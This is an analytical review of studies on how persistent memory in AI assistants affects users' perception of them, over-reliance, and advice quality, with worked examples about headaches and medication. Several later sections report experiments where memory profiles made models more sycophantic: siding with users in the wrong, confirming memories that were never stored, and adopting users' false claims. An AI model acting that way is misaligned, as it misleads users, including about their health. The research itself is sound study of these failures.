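Seeing an assistant more as a friend could even mean seeing it less as a doctor. Friends remember each other's headaches and ask about them, but most people know not to take a friend's diagnosis too seriously. In Lee and See's terms, friendship gives grounds for trusting someone's intentions, whereas a clinician's role also gives grounds for trusting their competence. Memory raised the impression of consciousness by 4.53 points, but this doesn't show that people see the assistant as a clinician, since nearly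 everyone believes their friends are conscious without considering them qualified to give medical care.

Google DeepMind's trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), came somewhat closer to measuring professional standing. In it, 992 people discussed relationship problems with an assistant on five consecutive days. Participants came to see the assistant as more competent over the five days, and memory made no difference to this. The researchers also asked, before and after, whether it was acceptable for people to seek advice or care from chatbots. Approval of both rose overall, but it ended slightly lower among people whose assistant had memory than among those whose assistant had none (d = −0.23 for advice and −0.16 for care).

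This is the opposite of what one would expect if being remembered made an assistant seem like a clinician, but the evidence is weak. The comparisons were exploratory and not corrected for the many outcomes tested, so the result for care (p = 0.036) could easily have arisen by chance. The questions were also about how people should use chatbots in general, and someone might disapprove of people seeking care from chatbots but still make an exception for her own.

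### What could make an assistant seem like a clinician

People recognise doctors mostly by their title and the setting where they meet them. An assistant has neither, so it would have to suggest the role through its behaviour. Four kinds of behaviour seem likely to do this, and only two of them depend on memory.

| Behaviour | What the assistant might write about headaches | Needs persistent memory? |
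|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | "When did they start, and does anything make them worse?" | No |
| Following up unprompted | "How have the headaches been since March?" | Yes |
| Tracking change | "You had them weekly in March and almost daily in June." | Yes, or connected records |
| Speaking with authority | "These are tension headaches." | No |

An assistant can seem like a therapist just by taking a user's history. ELIZA, the chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by working the user's own words into its replies. It used simple grammar rules and kept nothing like a case file.

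When an assistant remembers a user's headaches and asks how they have been, it could sound like a doctor or a sister. The question sounds more clinical if the assistant then asks about blurred vision than if it says it's sorry to hear it. Memory may therefore strengthen whichever role the assistant's manner already suggests. It would make a warm, joking assistant seem more like a friend, as it slightly did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and it might make one that asks orderly questions and gives firm conclusions seem more like a doctor. This is speculation, but if it is right, trials that use friendly or neutral assistants would miss the effect that people worry about, which is that memory makes an assistant seem like a clinician.

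Tracking change is probably the most distinctive of the four, since few friends do it. Ordinary chat memory also tends to be weakest at this, because tracking change requires dated and complete notes.

Users have some control over whether memory makes an assistant seem like a clinician. They can choose whether Claude's memory includes sensitive topics (Bonifacic, 2026, *How to edit Claude's memory*). If health counts as sensitive, people who exclude these topics will also lose most of the follow-up and tracking that could make Claude seem like a doctor. But Claude could still question them as a doctor would and sound just as confident.

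### How an experiment could isolate memory

A trial testing whether memory makes people see an assistant as a clinician would have to separate the effect of memory from the effects of better-fitting advice, warmth and a clinical manner, which usually change along with memory.

Better-fitting advice is the easiest to control for. Much as in the flossing study, the researchers would give two groups assistants with identical notes, but only one group's assistant would show what it remembered. In the coffee example, both assistants would give the same advice, but only the one with visible memory would mention the headaches in the spring. Any difference in perceived role would then come from the feeling of being remembered. Comparing the visible-memory group with a third group, whose assistant had no notes, would show the total effect of memory.

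To find out whether manner matters, half of each group would get an assistant that takes a history and states firm conclusions, and half would get a chatty one. Warmth would need to be the same throughout, perhaps fixed with a steering vector. Leaving aside the group without notes, the analysis would be

R = β₀ + β₁V + β₂C + β₃(V × C) + error.

Here R is how much the assistant seems like a doctor, V is 1 if its memory is visible and C is 1 if its manner is clinical. The effect of visible memory is β₁ with a chatty assistant and β₁ + β₃ with a clinical one. If β₁ were 2 points and β₃ were 8, visible memory would add only 2 points to R with a chatty assistant but 10 with a clinical one.

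How researchers measure the perceived role (R) matters as much as the study design. Before mentioning any roles, they could ask participants an open question, such as who the assistant would be if it were a person in their life. Participants could then rate it separately as a tool, friend, coach, therapist and doctor, so that a high score on one doesn't force a low score on another. To cover accountability, researchers should also ask whether participants expect the assistant to notice if they get worse, and whom they would blame if it didn't. Asking the same questions about participants' own GP and a close friend would provide the comparison needed to judge whether a given rating is high.

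Such a trial would need about 800 participants across the four groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average effect of visible memory of 0.2 standard deviations. It would need about 3,200 to have the same chance of detecting a β₃ of that size, because β₃ is a difference between two differences, each of which is uncertain. The trial by Kirk and colleagues has a sample size between these two.

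Long studies are harder to run than large ones, but importing memories could save researchers from waiting for a history to build up. They could recruit long-standing users of one assistant, give them another they had never used, with or without their history imported from the old one, and ask on the first day whether it seemed like their doctor.

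## Does memory make people follow advice they should reject?

The most direct test is the Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues. After five days of conversations, people whose assistant remembered them accepted about as many impossible suggestions as people whose assistant kept nothing from one day to the next. They accepted slightly more of the suggestions that would work, though the difference may be due to chance. So the trial gives no sign that memory causes over-reliance. But its bad advice was about paperclips, and people may respond differently to bad advice about their health.

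### How experiments measure over-reliance

The simplest measures count how often people agree with an assistant, or how often they change their answer to match it. Raees and Papangelis call these the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, and found each of them in eight of the experiments they reviewed. Where the answer is a number, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

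Suppose a woman guesses that a cup of coffee contains 60 mg of caffeine, her assistant says 100 mg, and she settles on 90 mg. She has moved 30 of the 40 mg towards the advice, so its weight is 0.75. The weight would be the same if the assistant were wrong.

Researchers can measure over-reliance by planting wrong advice. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly and three incorrectly. For example, it might say that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when bottlenose dolphins were. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked every answer and others never checked. People agreed with wrong answers more when the chatbot's manner was warm. The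 experiment didn't involve memory, but the same design would work with an assistant that remembered a month of earlier conversations with half of its users.

Studies of long-term use often measure dependence rather than over-reliance. In their review, Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a failure of judgement in a particular case, and overdependence as a pattern in which people substitute the system for their own judgement. Either can occur without the other. Someone can become dependent on an assistant whose advice is nearly always good, or follow a disastrous answer the first time they use one.

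### Impossible uses for a paperclip

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. The first had no personal information. The second had a memory of all earlier conversations, stored as a summary that a language model updated each night. The third started with a profile that Gemini had written from the person's answers to a long survey about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. Everyone filled in the survey, but only the third assistant used it.

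Participants talked to their assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day about relationships, including someone who drained their energy, an old hurt, and a difficult conversation they needed to plan. The researchers instructed both personalised assistants to use what they knew without announcing it. For instance, if a user liked quiet places, the assistant should recommend the library as a quiet spot without mentioning the preference. Participants in the memory group still rated their assistant as considerably more personalised than the control group did (d = 0.67), on questions that included whether it seemed to know them well.

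After the fifth conversation, the researchers asked everyone to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They offered $0.10 for each use that was physically possible, plus $2 if every use was, though in the end they paid everyone the full $4. Anyone who got stuck could open a box of suggestions from "the assistant". The researchers had prepared the same 20 suggestions for everyone in advance. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router or changing a phone's SIM card, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions in each person's final list.

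| Suggestions accepted, compared with the control group | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible (of 10) | 0.12 more (d = 0.05) | 0.17 more (d = 0.07) |
| Plausible (of 10) | 0.48 more (d = 0.17) | 0.28 more (d = 0.10) |

Only the 0.48 was statistically significant (p = 0.027). Like the trial's results on attitudes to chatbots, it comes from an exploratory, uncorrected comparison.

The results also don't show that memory made people more discerning. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.06 to 0.90 for plausible suggestions and from −0.27 to 0.51 for impossible ones, so the two effects could easily be the same size. If both estimates are exactly right, memory led people to accept slightly more suggestions of both kinds, with one extra impossible suggestion for every four extra plausible ones. People could then do better overall while also accepting more bad suggestions.

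Another problem with the task is that some of the "impossible" uses are possible. A magnetised paperclip works as a compass needle, and people pick locks with bent paperclips, yet the researchers counted both as over-reliance. This mistake affects all three groups, so it doesn't favour memory, but it adds noise that could hide a small difference.

The bonus may also have had an odd effect. Someone who was sure of the rest of her list would gain $0.10 by adding a valid suggestion and lose $2 by adding an invalid one. If p is the chance that the suggestion is valid, adding it pays only when

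0.10 × p > 2 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 95%. That should have made people careful. But someone who thought she had already lost the bonus could add every remaining suggestion for free, because further mistakes cost nothing. A high score could therefore come from reading the rules closely and not from trusting the assistant.

### What memory changed during the week

The researchers also asked for ratings after every conversation and used a language model to count how many things people disclosed. The table gives the results in points. The paper's d values for these daily measures are hard to compare with those from other studies because the researchers divided by the variation within each person and left out the differences between people, which makes effects look larger.

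| Measure | Rise per day | Memory compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the assistant | 0.15 | 0.03 higher on average |
| Assistant's competence | 0.14 | 0.03 lower on day one |
| Conversation felt intimate or deep | 0.11 | 0.11 lower on day one |
| Disclosures counted | 0.16 | 0.30 higher on average |
| Would act on today's advice | 0.08 | 0.34 lower on day one |

The difference in willingness to act on advice is the only significant one in the last column. The difference in disclosures was not quite significant (p = 0.052), although disclosures rose faster with memory, by an extra 0.10 a day (p = 0.011, also uncorrected). The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. People in the memory group didn't consider their conversations any deeper, so they may have told the assistant more without noticing, or may only have been confirming and updating information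 it already had.

People whose assistant had memory said they were less willing to follow its advice. Stored memories can't have caused this gap, because it was already there after the first conversation, when the assistant had no earlier conversations to remember. The result therefore doesn't rule out that remembering past conversations leads to over-reliance.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent an assistant that seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That could explain why the survey group was less willing to act on advice at first, but not why the memory group was too, since its assistant knew nothing about them yet. The researchers give a better explanation in a footnote: both personalised assistants had instructions that the control assistant lacked. For example, they were told that "very few of your responses should be generic", which is hard to follow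 without any information about the user. In the prompts printed in the paper, only the personalised assistants were also told to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions, although the researchers write elsewhere that they made a change of this kind for every group.

The trial therefore compared having both memory and a different set of instructions with having neither. The gap in willingness to act on advice shrank by only about 0.02 points a day in the memory group, indistinguishable from no change, so whatever caused the gap probably lasted all week. The same cause might also explain why people in the memory group became slightly less approving of seeking advice from chatbots in general. The paperclip result is also harder to interpret, because the instructions could have made people warier of the assistant while memory made them more trusting, and the two effects could have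 cancelled out.

The researchers also asked people how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from various sources. After the five days, adjusting for their answers before the trial, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot than a friend (by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale), an expert such as a therapist (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26). Comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups, which didn't differ from each other. It held steady in the survey group, which ended up 0.30 points more comfortable with experts than the control group.

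The memory group did not become less comfortable with human advisers than the control group, whose assistant recalled nothing. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that memory itself discourages people from asking a friend or a therapist. This result does not support Akbulut and colleagues' view that an assistant that recalls yesterday's conversation may seem more like a person than one that draws on a questionnaire, and so may replace human advisers more easily.

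### How much can the paperclip result support?

The researchers planned for 380 people in each group, enough for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30, but ended up with about 330. For impossible suggestions, the confidence interval for memory's effect runs from roughly d = −0.11 to 0.21, so a medium effect on this task is very unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. If the true effect were 0.1, a trial of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

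The chain from feeling known to over-relying would also predict a small effect. Memory raised the sense of personalisation by 0.67 standard deviations. If each of the three later links passed on half of the effect, over-reliance would rise by 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.08, which is well inside the interval. For over-reliance to rise by more than 0.21, each link would have to pass on more than about two thirds. The trial is decent evidence against a chain that strong, but it can't distinguish a weaker chain from no chain.

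Five days is also a short time. By the last conversation, the assistant had a summary of only four earlier ones, and people had little reason to feel that it had followed their lives over time.

The biggest weakness is that most adults can tell without help that a paperclip won't slice a loaf of bread. According to research that Ibrahim and colleagues review, people's reliance on a system depends on how likely they think it and they themselves are to be right, and on what is at stake. Someone wondering whether her headaches need a scan has much less confidence in her own judgement than someone deciding whether a paperclip can cut bread, and much more to lose.

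The paperclip suggestions were also a fixed list in a box, not part of a conversation, and the list didn't answer objections or bring up anything personal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people were substantially more likely to be swayed by a conversation with a language model than by a bare statement of which answer it considered correct. In a conversation, an assistant can answer an objection, and one with memory can bring up something personal while doing so.

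What the assistant had learned about a person's sister or ex-husband was irrelevant to paperclips, so people whose trust was specific, in Lee and See's terms, had no reason to take its ideas about them more seriously. The result is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that being remembered doesn't make people credulous about everything. But memories of someone's headaches are relevant to advice about headaches, so people might give that advice more weight, reasonably or mistakenly. The trial didn't test advice of this kind.

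### Tailoring an argument doesn't test recall

The flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues used a subject that was harder for participants to judge. The city was fictional, so they had no prior knowledge of it to weigh against the chatbot's claim that the experts had exaggerated the risks. All four versions of the chatbot used the same arguments. One related them to the participant's job or hobbies, one was warm, with praise and emojis, one did both, and the plain version did neither.

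Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched the other way, so people weren't changing their minds at random. Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed these decisions, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. On its measure of persuasion, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. A yes-or-no decision also contains less information than that measure.

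The plain assistant was the most persuasive. The researchers measured persuasion as the drop in people's confidence in the experts on a 100-point scale. Tailoring alone made the drop about 7 points smaller, and so did warmth alone. With both, the chatbot was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations they didn't test. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the added analogies contained no information about the budget, which may have diluted the argument. People may also have taken the tailoring as a sign that the chatbot was trying to win them over.

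These results don't show how people respond to being remembered, because the participants had only just entered their job and hobbies. The chatbot also told them it was tailoring its responses, with a phrase that began "Let me explain it based on your background".

The experiment also didn't measure over-reliance. The researchers had invented both the experts' opinions and the chatbot's, and neither side was right, so a switch shows only that the chatbot had influence. Still, more than half of the people who had accepted the experts' advice dropped it after a few minutes with the plain version of the chatbot, which knew nothing about them. If people over-rely on assistants in situations like this, they evidently don't need to feel that the assistant knows them.

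### Repeated exposure as a rival explanation

If people rely too much on an assistant they have used for a year, the cause could be repeated use rather than its memory. In that case, switching memory off wouldn't reduce their overreliance.

The Google DeepMind trial supports this explanation for people's ratings. The control group's assistant remembered nothing from previous days, yet people's ratings of how close they felt to it rose by about 0.6 points over the week. The average difference between having memory and not having it was only 0.03 points. The control group also found the assistant more useful each day. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure affected these ratings more than personalisation did. Part of the rise may have come from the topics, though. In the paper's numbering, they begin with the ideals of a healthy relationship and end with a specific conversation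 the person needs to have, and advice on the last topic is easier to act on.

But the trial can't show that repeated exposure increases over-reliance. Participants did the paperclip task only once, at the end, and no group did it without first having a week of conversations. If those conversations had doubled the number of impossible suggestions people accepted, both with and without memory, comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal it.

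Jones and colleagues tested more directly how reliance changes with use. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. Some had an assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. Some of the experiments also included an assistant that was right half the time.

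When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant more than the inaccurate one (67% of the time compared with 21%). Without feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. The researchers attributed this to people being unable to tell the two apart without feedback, not to a preference for being misled.

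Reliance in these experiments tended to start high rather than grow with use, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the one experiment that also used human advisers, who were other participants and not professionals, people trusted the language model 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Repeated use may therefore fail to correct over-reliance rather than create it. Five conversations in one experiment are a poor guide to months of use, but people are likely to lack clear feedback there too. If an assistant tells a woman that coffee is causing her headaches and they fade for some other reason, she will probably credit the assistant.

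### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The usual evidence on longer use is a 28-day ChatGPT trial that MIT and OpenAI ran. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

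People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people, and scored higher on problematic use and emotional dependence. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with an emotional dependence score 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale. The average score after the first week was only 1.45, so most people showed little dependence.

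These results don't establish whether heavy use makes people dependent, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but not the amount of use. Beyond the five minutes, people talked for as long as they liked. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. A man whose partner left him in the third week might start talking to ChatGPT for half an hour every night and also feel that he couldn't manage without it, even if the extra minutes did nothing to make him dependent. The researchers adjusted for people's dependence after the first week, but that wouldn't account for a break-up two weeks later. To find out what heavy use does, they would have had to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

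The trial also can't separate the effects of use from those of memory. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), the companion report, states that memory was on in both the text and voice versions. People who talked to ChatGPT more also gave it more to remember, so if heavy use did make them dependent, memory may or may not have contributed. The trial had no group without a chatbot, either. Kirk and colleagues did vary memory separately in their month-long trial, but they asked people whether they had acted on the assistant's advice, not whether the advice was good.

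Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, draw a stronger conclusion about what they call "ordinary exposure". Their paper is a later analysis of the same 981-person trial rather than a second study, and two of its four authors also worked on the original. It compares people's preferences for talking to a human or an AI about personal issues before and after the 28 days.

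| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
| Own choice | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

This comparison is stronger than the one based on daily minutes because the researchers assigned the topics at random. It could still be biased, since 61% of those who enrolled didn't finish, and people who disliked discussing their feelings with ChatGPT may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group.

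Taken at face value, though, the result suggests that exposure alone isn't the explanation. People who discussed non-personal topics also used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and their preferences hardly changed. The topic seems to have mattered more than repeated use. Memory might have contributed, because a month of personal conversations gives an assistant far more intimate details to bring up than a month of history questions. But everyone in the trial used an assistant with memory, so the data can't support Shi and colleagues' claim that memory speeds up attachment.

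The same trial gave different results depending on the measure. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who chose their own. Yet in the later analysis, the personal group's preferences had shifted furthest towards AI. People can evidently come to prefer talking to a chatbot without feeling that they need it. People who prefer a chatbot or feel they need it might still ignore its bad advice, but neither paper measured this.

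Researchers could test whether exposure to the assistant or its memory better explains over-reliance by assigning people to use it for one day or thirty days, with memory on or off, and then having it give them wrong advice about something they can't easily check. If over-reliance rose between day one and day thirty by the same amount with memory on and off, that would point to exposure, while a rise only with memory on would point to memory.

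Even that experiment would cover only part of memory's effect. Planted advice, like the paperclip list, is the same for everyone, so memory can change how people respond to it but not its content. In ordinary use, memory can change both. If an assistant's notes about a user make it more inclined to agree with her, it could give her more bad advice, and she could end up following more of it without trusting the assistant any more than before.

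## Does memory make the advice itself better or worse?

Following an assistant more readily because it has memory is reasonable if memory improves its advice, but harmful if memory makes the advice worse. If 10 of every 100 pieces of advice are wrong, someone who follows 70% of wrong advice will follow 7 of them. If 30 are wrong, the same person will follow 21.

Memory can make advice more useful when it contains a fact the user left out of their question, and less accurate when it contains a mistake the user made. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly on questions chosen to bring out one or the other.

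### When context improves an answer

People don't always know which details matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 participants, which found that an assistant often has to ask for relevant details because people may not volunteer them. Participants valued being asked, even when it delayed the answer. Memory could supply some of those details without the assistant having to ask.

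In a hypothetical case, a man tells his assistant in January that penicillin once made his face swell. In June he asks what a dentist is likely to prescribe for an infected tooth. Without memory, the assistant might answer that dentists often prescribe amoxicillin and explain how people usually take it. If he doesn't know that amoxicillin is a penicillin, he may not think to mention his allergy. With memory, the assistant has a note of the reaction in its prompt and can tell him not to take amoxicillin and to remind the dentist, who can prescribe something else. He has good reason to follow the second answer more readily than the first.

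In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Google researchers Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical records improve an AI's health advice. They matched 2,257 health questions with the anonymised records of 1,945 patients. Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question three times: with no record, with a summary of about 270 words, and with the full clinical notes, which averaged nearly 13,000 words. Clinicians rated the helpfulness of the answers to a sample of 95 questions on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. The summary was about as useful as the full notes, which is encouraging for assistants that store short notes.

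The clinicians found no significant gain in safety or accuracy, partly because the generic answers already scored close to the maximum. They also knew each patient's history when they rated the answers, so they could mark down a generic answer for missing a drug or an allergy. On the same questions, an automated rater's helpfulness scores rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.95 with full notes, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that use only automated raters.

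Two of those studies found that context improves safety scores. In *CASTLE* (2026), student profiles raised the average score of all six models shown. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports higher scores on all five dimensions when eight models that process both images and text had the user's background. But one of those dimensions was personalisation, and an answer written without the user's background can hardly score well on that.

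Real conversations suggest that assistants could give better advice by using what people have told them. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had a language model rate the risk of ChatGPT's responses in 5,657 health conversations twice, first without the user's history and then with a profile drawn from earlier conversations. About one in four conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, since a workout that suits most people can injure someone recovering from surgery.

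In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually already disclosed the relevant fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT had adapted its tone and content to the user without adding a warning or suggesting a doctor. The study doesn't show how memory affected the advice, because some of the conversations took place before ChatGPT had any memory and the researchers built the profiles themselves. A scoring model may also identify more problems when it has a list of the user's illnesses.

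### When the assistant takes the user's side

A memory profile that includes useful facts, such as an allergy, also includes the user's opinions, hopes and flattering accounts of their arguments. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person was in the wrong. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context, and the change in percentage points when the model also had a student's full conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

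| Model | No context | With full conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The short profile had more effect than the conversations it came from, perhaps because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. Information about a student also seems to have mattered little, because sycophancy didn't rise significantly when the model had a more accurate picture of the student's personality. Even unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

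Memory profiles had no clear effect on two of the five models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1. Jain and colleagues suggest that Llama 4 Scout may build poor profiles. They don't explain the result for GPT 5.1, which may be more resistant or may need a different kind of prompt. Replies were also limited to 75 words, which left little room for tactful criticism.

A larger study at Meta found a smaller effect, but found it in every model tested. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for 953 fictional users, each designed to get an assistant to agree with that particular user. They measured inappropriate agreement, defined as endorsing a claim or self-assessment that calls for correction. The table gives the average change across 14 models compared with the message alone.

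| Text placed before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching user profile | +6.97 |
| Another user's profile | little change |
| Matching profile, then a long maths and science conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Long maths and science conversation alone | −1.45 |

The long conversations ran to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. The maths and science conversation lowered agreement by 1.45 points on its own, so the profile contributed 2.42 + 1.45, or 3.87 points. A little over half of the profile's effect therefore remained when a long conversation separated it from the question. A stored profile may have the most influence in a new chat, where the notes typically come just before the first question.

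The effect of a matching profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it was no smaller when the stakes were higher. The user's attitude made a bigger difference than the profile. Without any context, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it.

The two studies appear to conflict on whether a profile has to match the question to increase sycophancy. Any student could have asked about the Reddit conflicts, yet profiles raised sycophancy sharply in three models, while an unrelated profile had very little effect in the Meta study. The instruction to personalise may explain the difference. The Meta messages also appealed to one user's particular views, so another user's profile was less likely to make a model agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their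 experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such sycophancy occurs in real use.

### Remembering too much, and remembering things that never happened

An assistant can overuse its memory of a user in ways other than agreeing with them. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the term over-personalisation for three problems and tests for them with 1,700 questions.

The first problem is irrelevance. If someone who loves cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, the answer shouldn't mention cooking. Some questions invite this mistake because they sound related to the user's interests but aren't, as when a keen camper asks what makes a film camp. The second problem is repetition, where the assistant keeps returning to the same few facts about the user and so gives nearly the same answer to different questions.

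The third is sycophancy, which Hu and colleagues divide into accepting the user's factual errors, taking her side in moral disputes, and confirming memories that the system never stored. A user might ask, "Remember when my doctor said I could double the dose?" If there is no such record, the assistant should tell her so. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 for resisting false memories when it had no memory system, and between 22 and 27 with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 without a memory system, and between 14 and 17 with one. This failure is especially bad for a person who thinks of the assistant as keeping her medical history, because the assistant seems to confirm something that nobody ever recorded.

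Adding memory lowered assistants' overall scores by between 26% and 61% in tests by Hu and colleagues. Those figures exaggerate the harm, because an assistant without memory can't bring up a user's hobbies and so gets a nearly perfect score for avoiding irrelevance. Three quarters of the questions also test for irrelevance or repetition. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting factual errors fell from 81 to between 38 and 44, which is more worrying.

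Part of the cause seems to be that memory systems retrieve notes even when none are relevant to the question. The models then gave the retrieved notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the weight a model gives to each piece of text as it generates the next word. The extra attention doesn't prove that the notes determined the answer, but it is consistent with the other results.

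### Does memory lower accuracy?

A June 2026 press report that memory makes assistants less accurate goes back to research at Writer, an AI company that promoted the work in *Personalized AI might be taking your side over the truth* (2026). Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues describe the main experiments in *Recalling Too Well* (2026). They simulated conversations in which a user insists on something false, for example that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA (it pairs with thymine), and an assistant politely corrects her. One of three commercial memory systems then took notes on the conversation. Finally, a model answered a multiple-choice question for which the user's belief implied a wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2.

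| What GPT-5.2 had from the earlier conversation | Accuracy, science and medicine | Accuracy, moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| The full conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes by Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |
| Notes by MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes by Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |

Accuracy fell, as the press report said, but how much depended heavily on the subject. In science and medicine it fell by about two points, even though the researchers had designed the earlier conversations to mislead. On moral questions, which had only two possible answers, GPT-5.2's accuracy with Mem0's notes was close to chance. This may be because a model treats a moral view as a preference to respect, which makes less sense for a factual claim, such as one about DNA.

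The full conversations did much less damage than the notes, which tended to keep the user's claim and leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one 44% of the time on moral questions when the earlier assistant had agreed with the user, and 42% when it had challenged her. The rate fell to 7% if the user accepted the correction. Replacing the notes with a summary of similar length that covered both speakers cut the rate from 41% to 13%. The problem therefore comes largely from how these systems take notes.

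Correct notes also helped. When the simulated user had been right, stored information corrected 38–43% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers in science and medicine and 72–87% of those on moral questions. But the model had initially got only about 10 of the 200 moral questions wrong, so there was little room for improvement. The better a model is without memory, the more harm a careless note can do relative to the benefit of a good one.

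Memory also reduced accuracy in other tests. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a false memory before a factual question cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%, the largest drop among three models. *Memadapter* (2026) used only accurate and relevant memories, but accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. In every case where a right answer became wrong, the model had followed the memory. The percentages would be consistent with a test of only 75 questions and 14 fewer correct answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

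An accurate note can make advice worse if the assistant applies it to the wrong question. Suppose an assistant has stored that a woman prefers to avoid medication, and she asks which treatment works best for her condition. Her preference is relevant to which treatment she chooses, but not to which one works best. If the assistant lets her preference decide the answer, it may tell her that a non-drug treatment is the most effective when a drug works better.

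### How a bad memory enters and stays

Many memories become outdated because people don't mention that something has ended. Suppose the woman with the headaches tells her assistant in April that she has started taking amitriptyline, a drug that can prevent headaches but also cause drowsiness. She stops in July and doesn't mention it, so the April note stays unchanged. Sayres and colleagues saw similar errors with medical records, where Gemini sometimes treated discontinued drugs as current. An automated rater flagged problems with time in 2.8% of answers based on the short summary and 5.7% of those based on full notes, apparently because a longer history contains more old facts that a model can confuse with new ones.

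Other notes are wrong from the start, as when a system saves a misconception without its correction. Some attribute facts about another person to the user. Only 46–64% of the health conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied were clearly about the user's own health. If a man asks about his mother's diabetes, the system could mistakenly record that he has it. Gemini made this kind of mistake even with clinical notes, attributing conditions in the family history to the patient.

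In September, the woman asks why she is so tired. If the assistant answers that amitriptyline could be the reason, she can see that its note is out of date and tell it she stopped taking the drug. But the note could also lead the assistant to treat tiredness as expected and leave out anaemia without mentioning the drug, and nothing in that answer would look wrong to her. When Gemini had a patient's record and a question about treating red skin, it similarly considered only causes that fitted the patient's known conditions, which clinicians flagged as potentially harmful.

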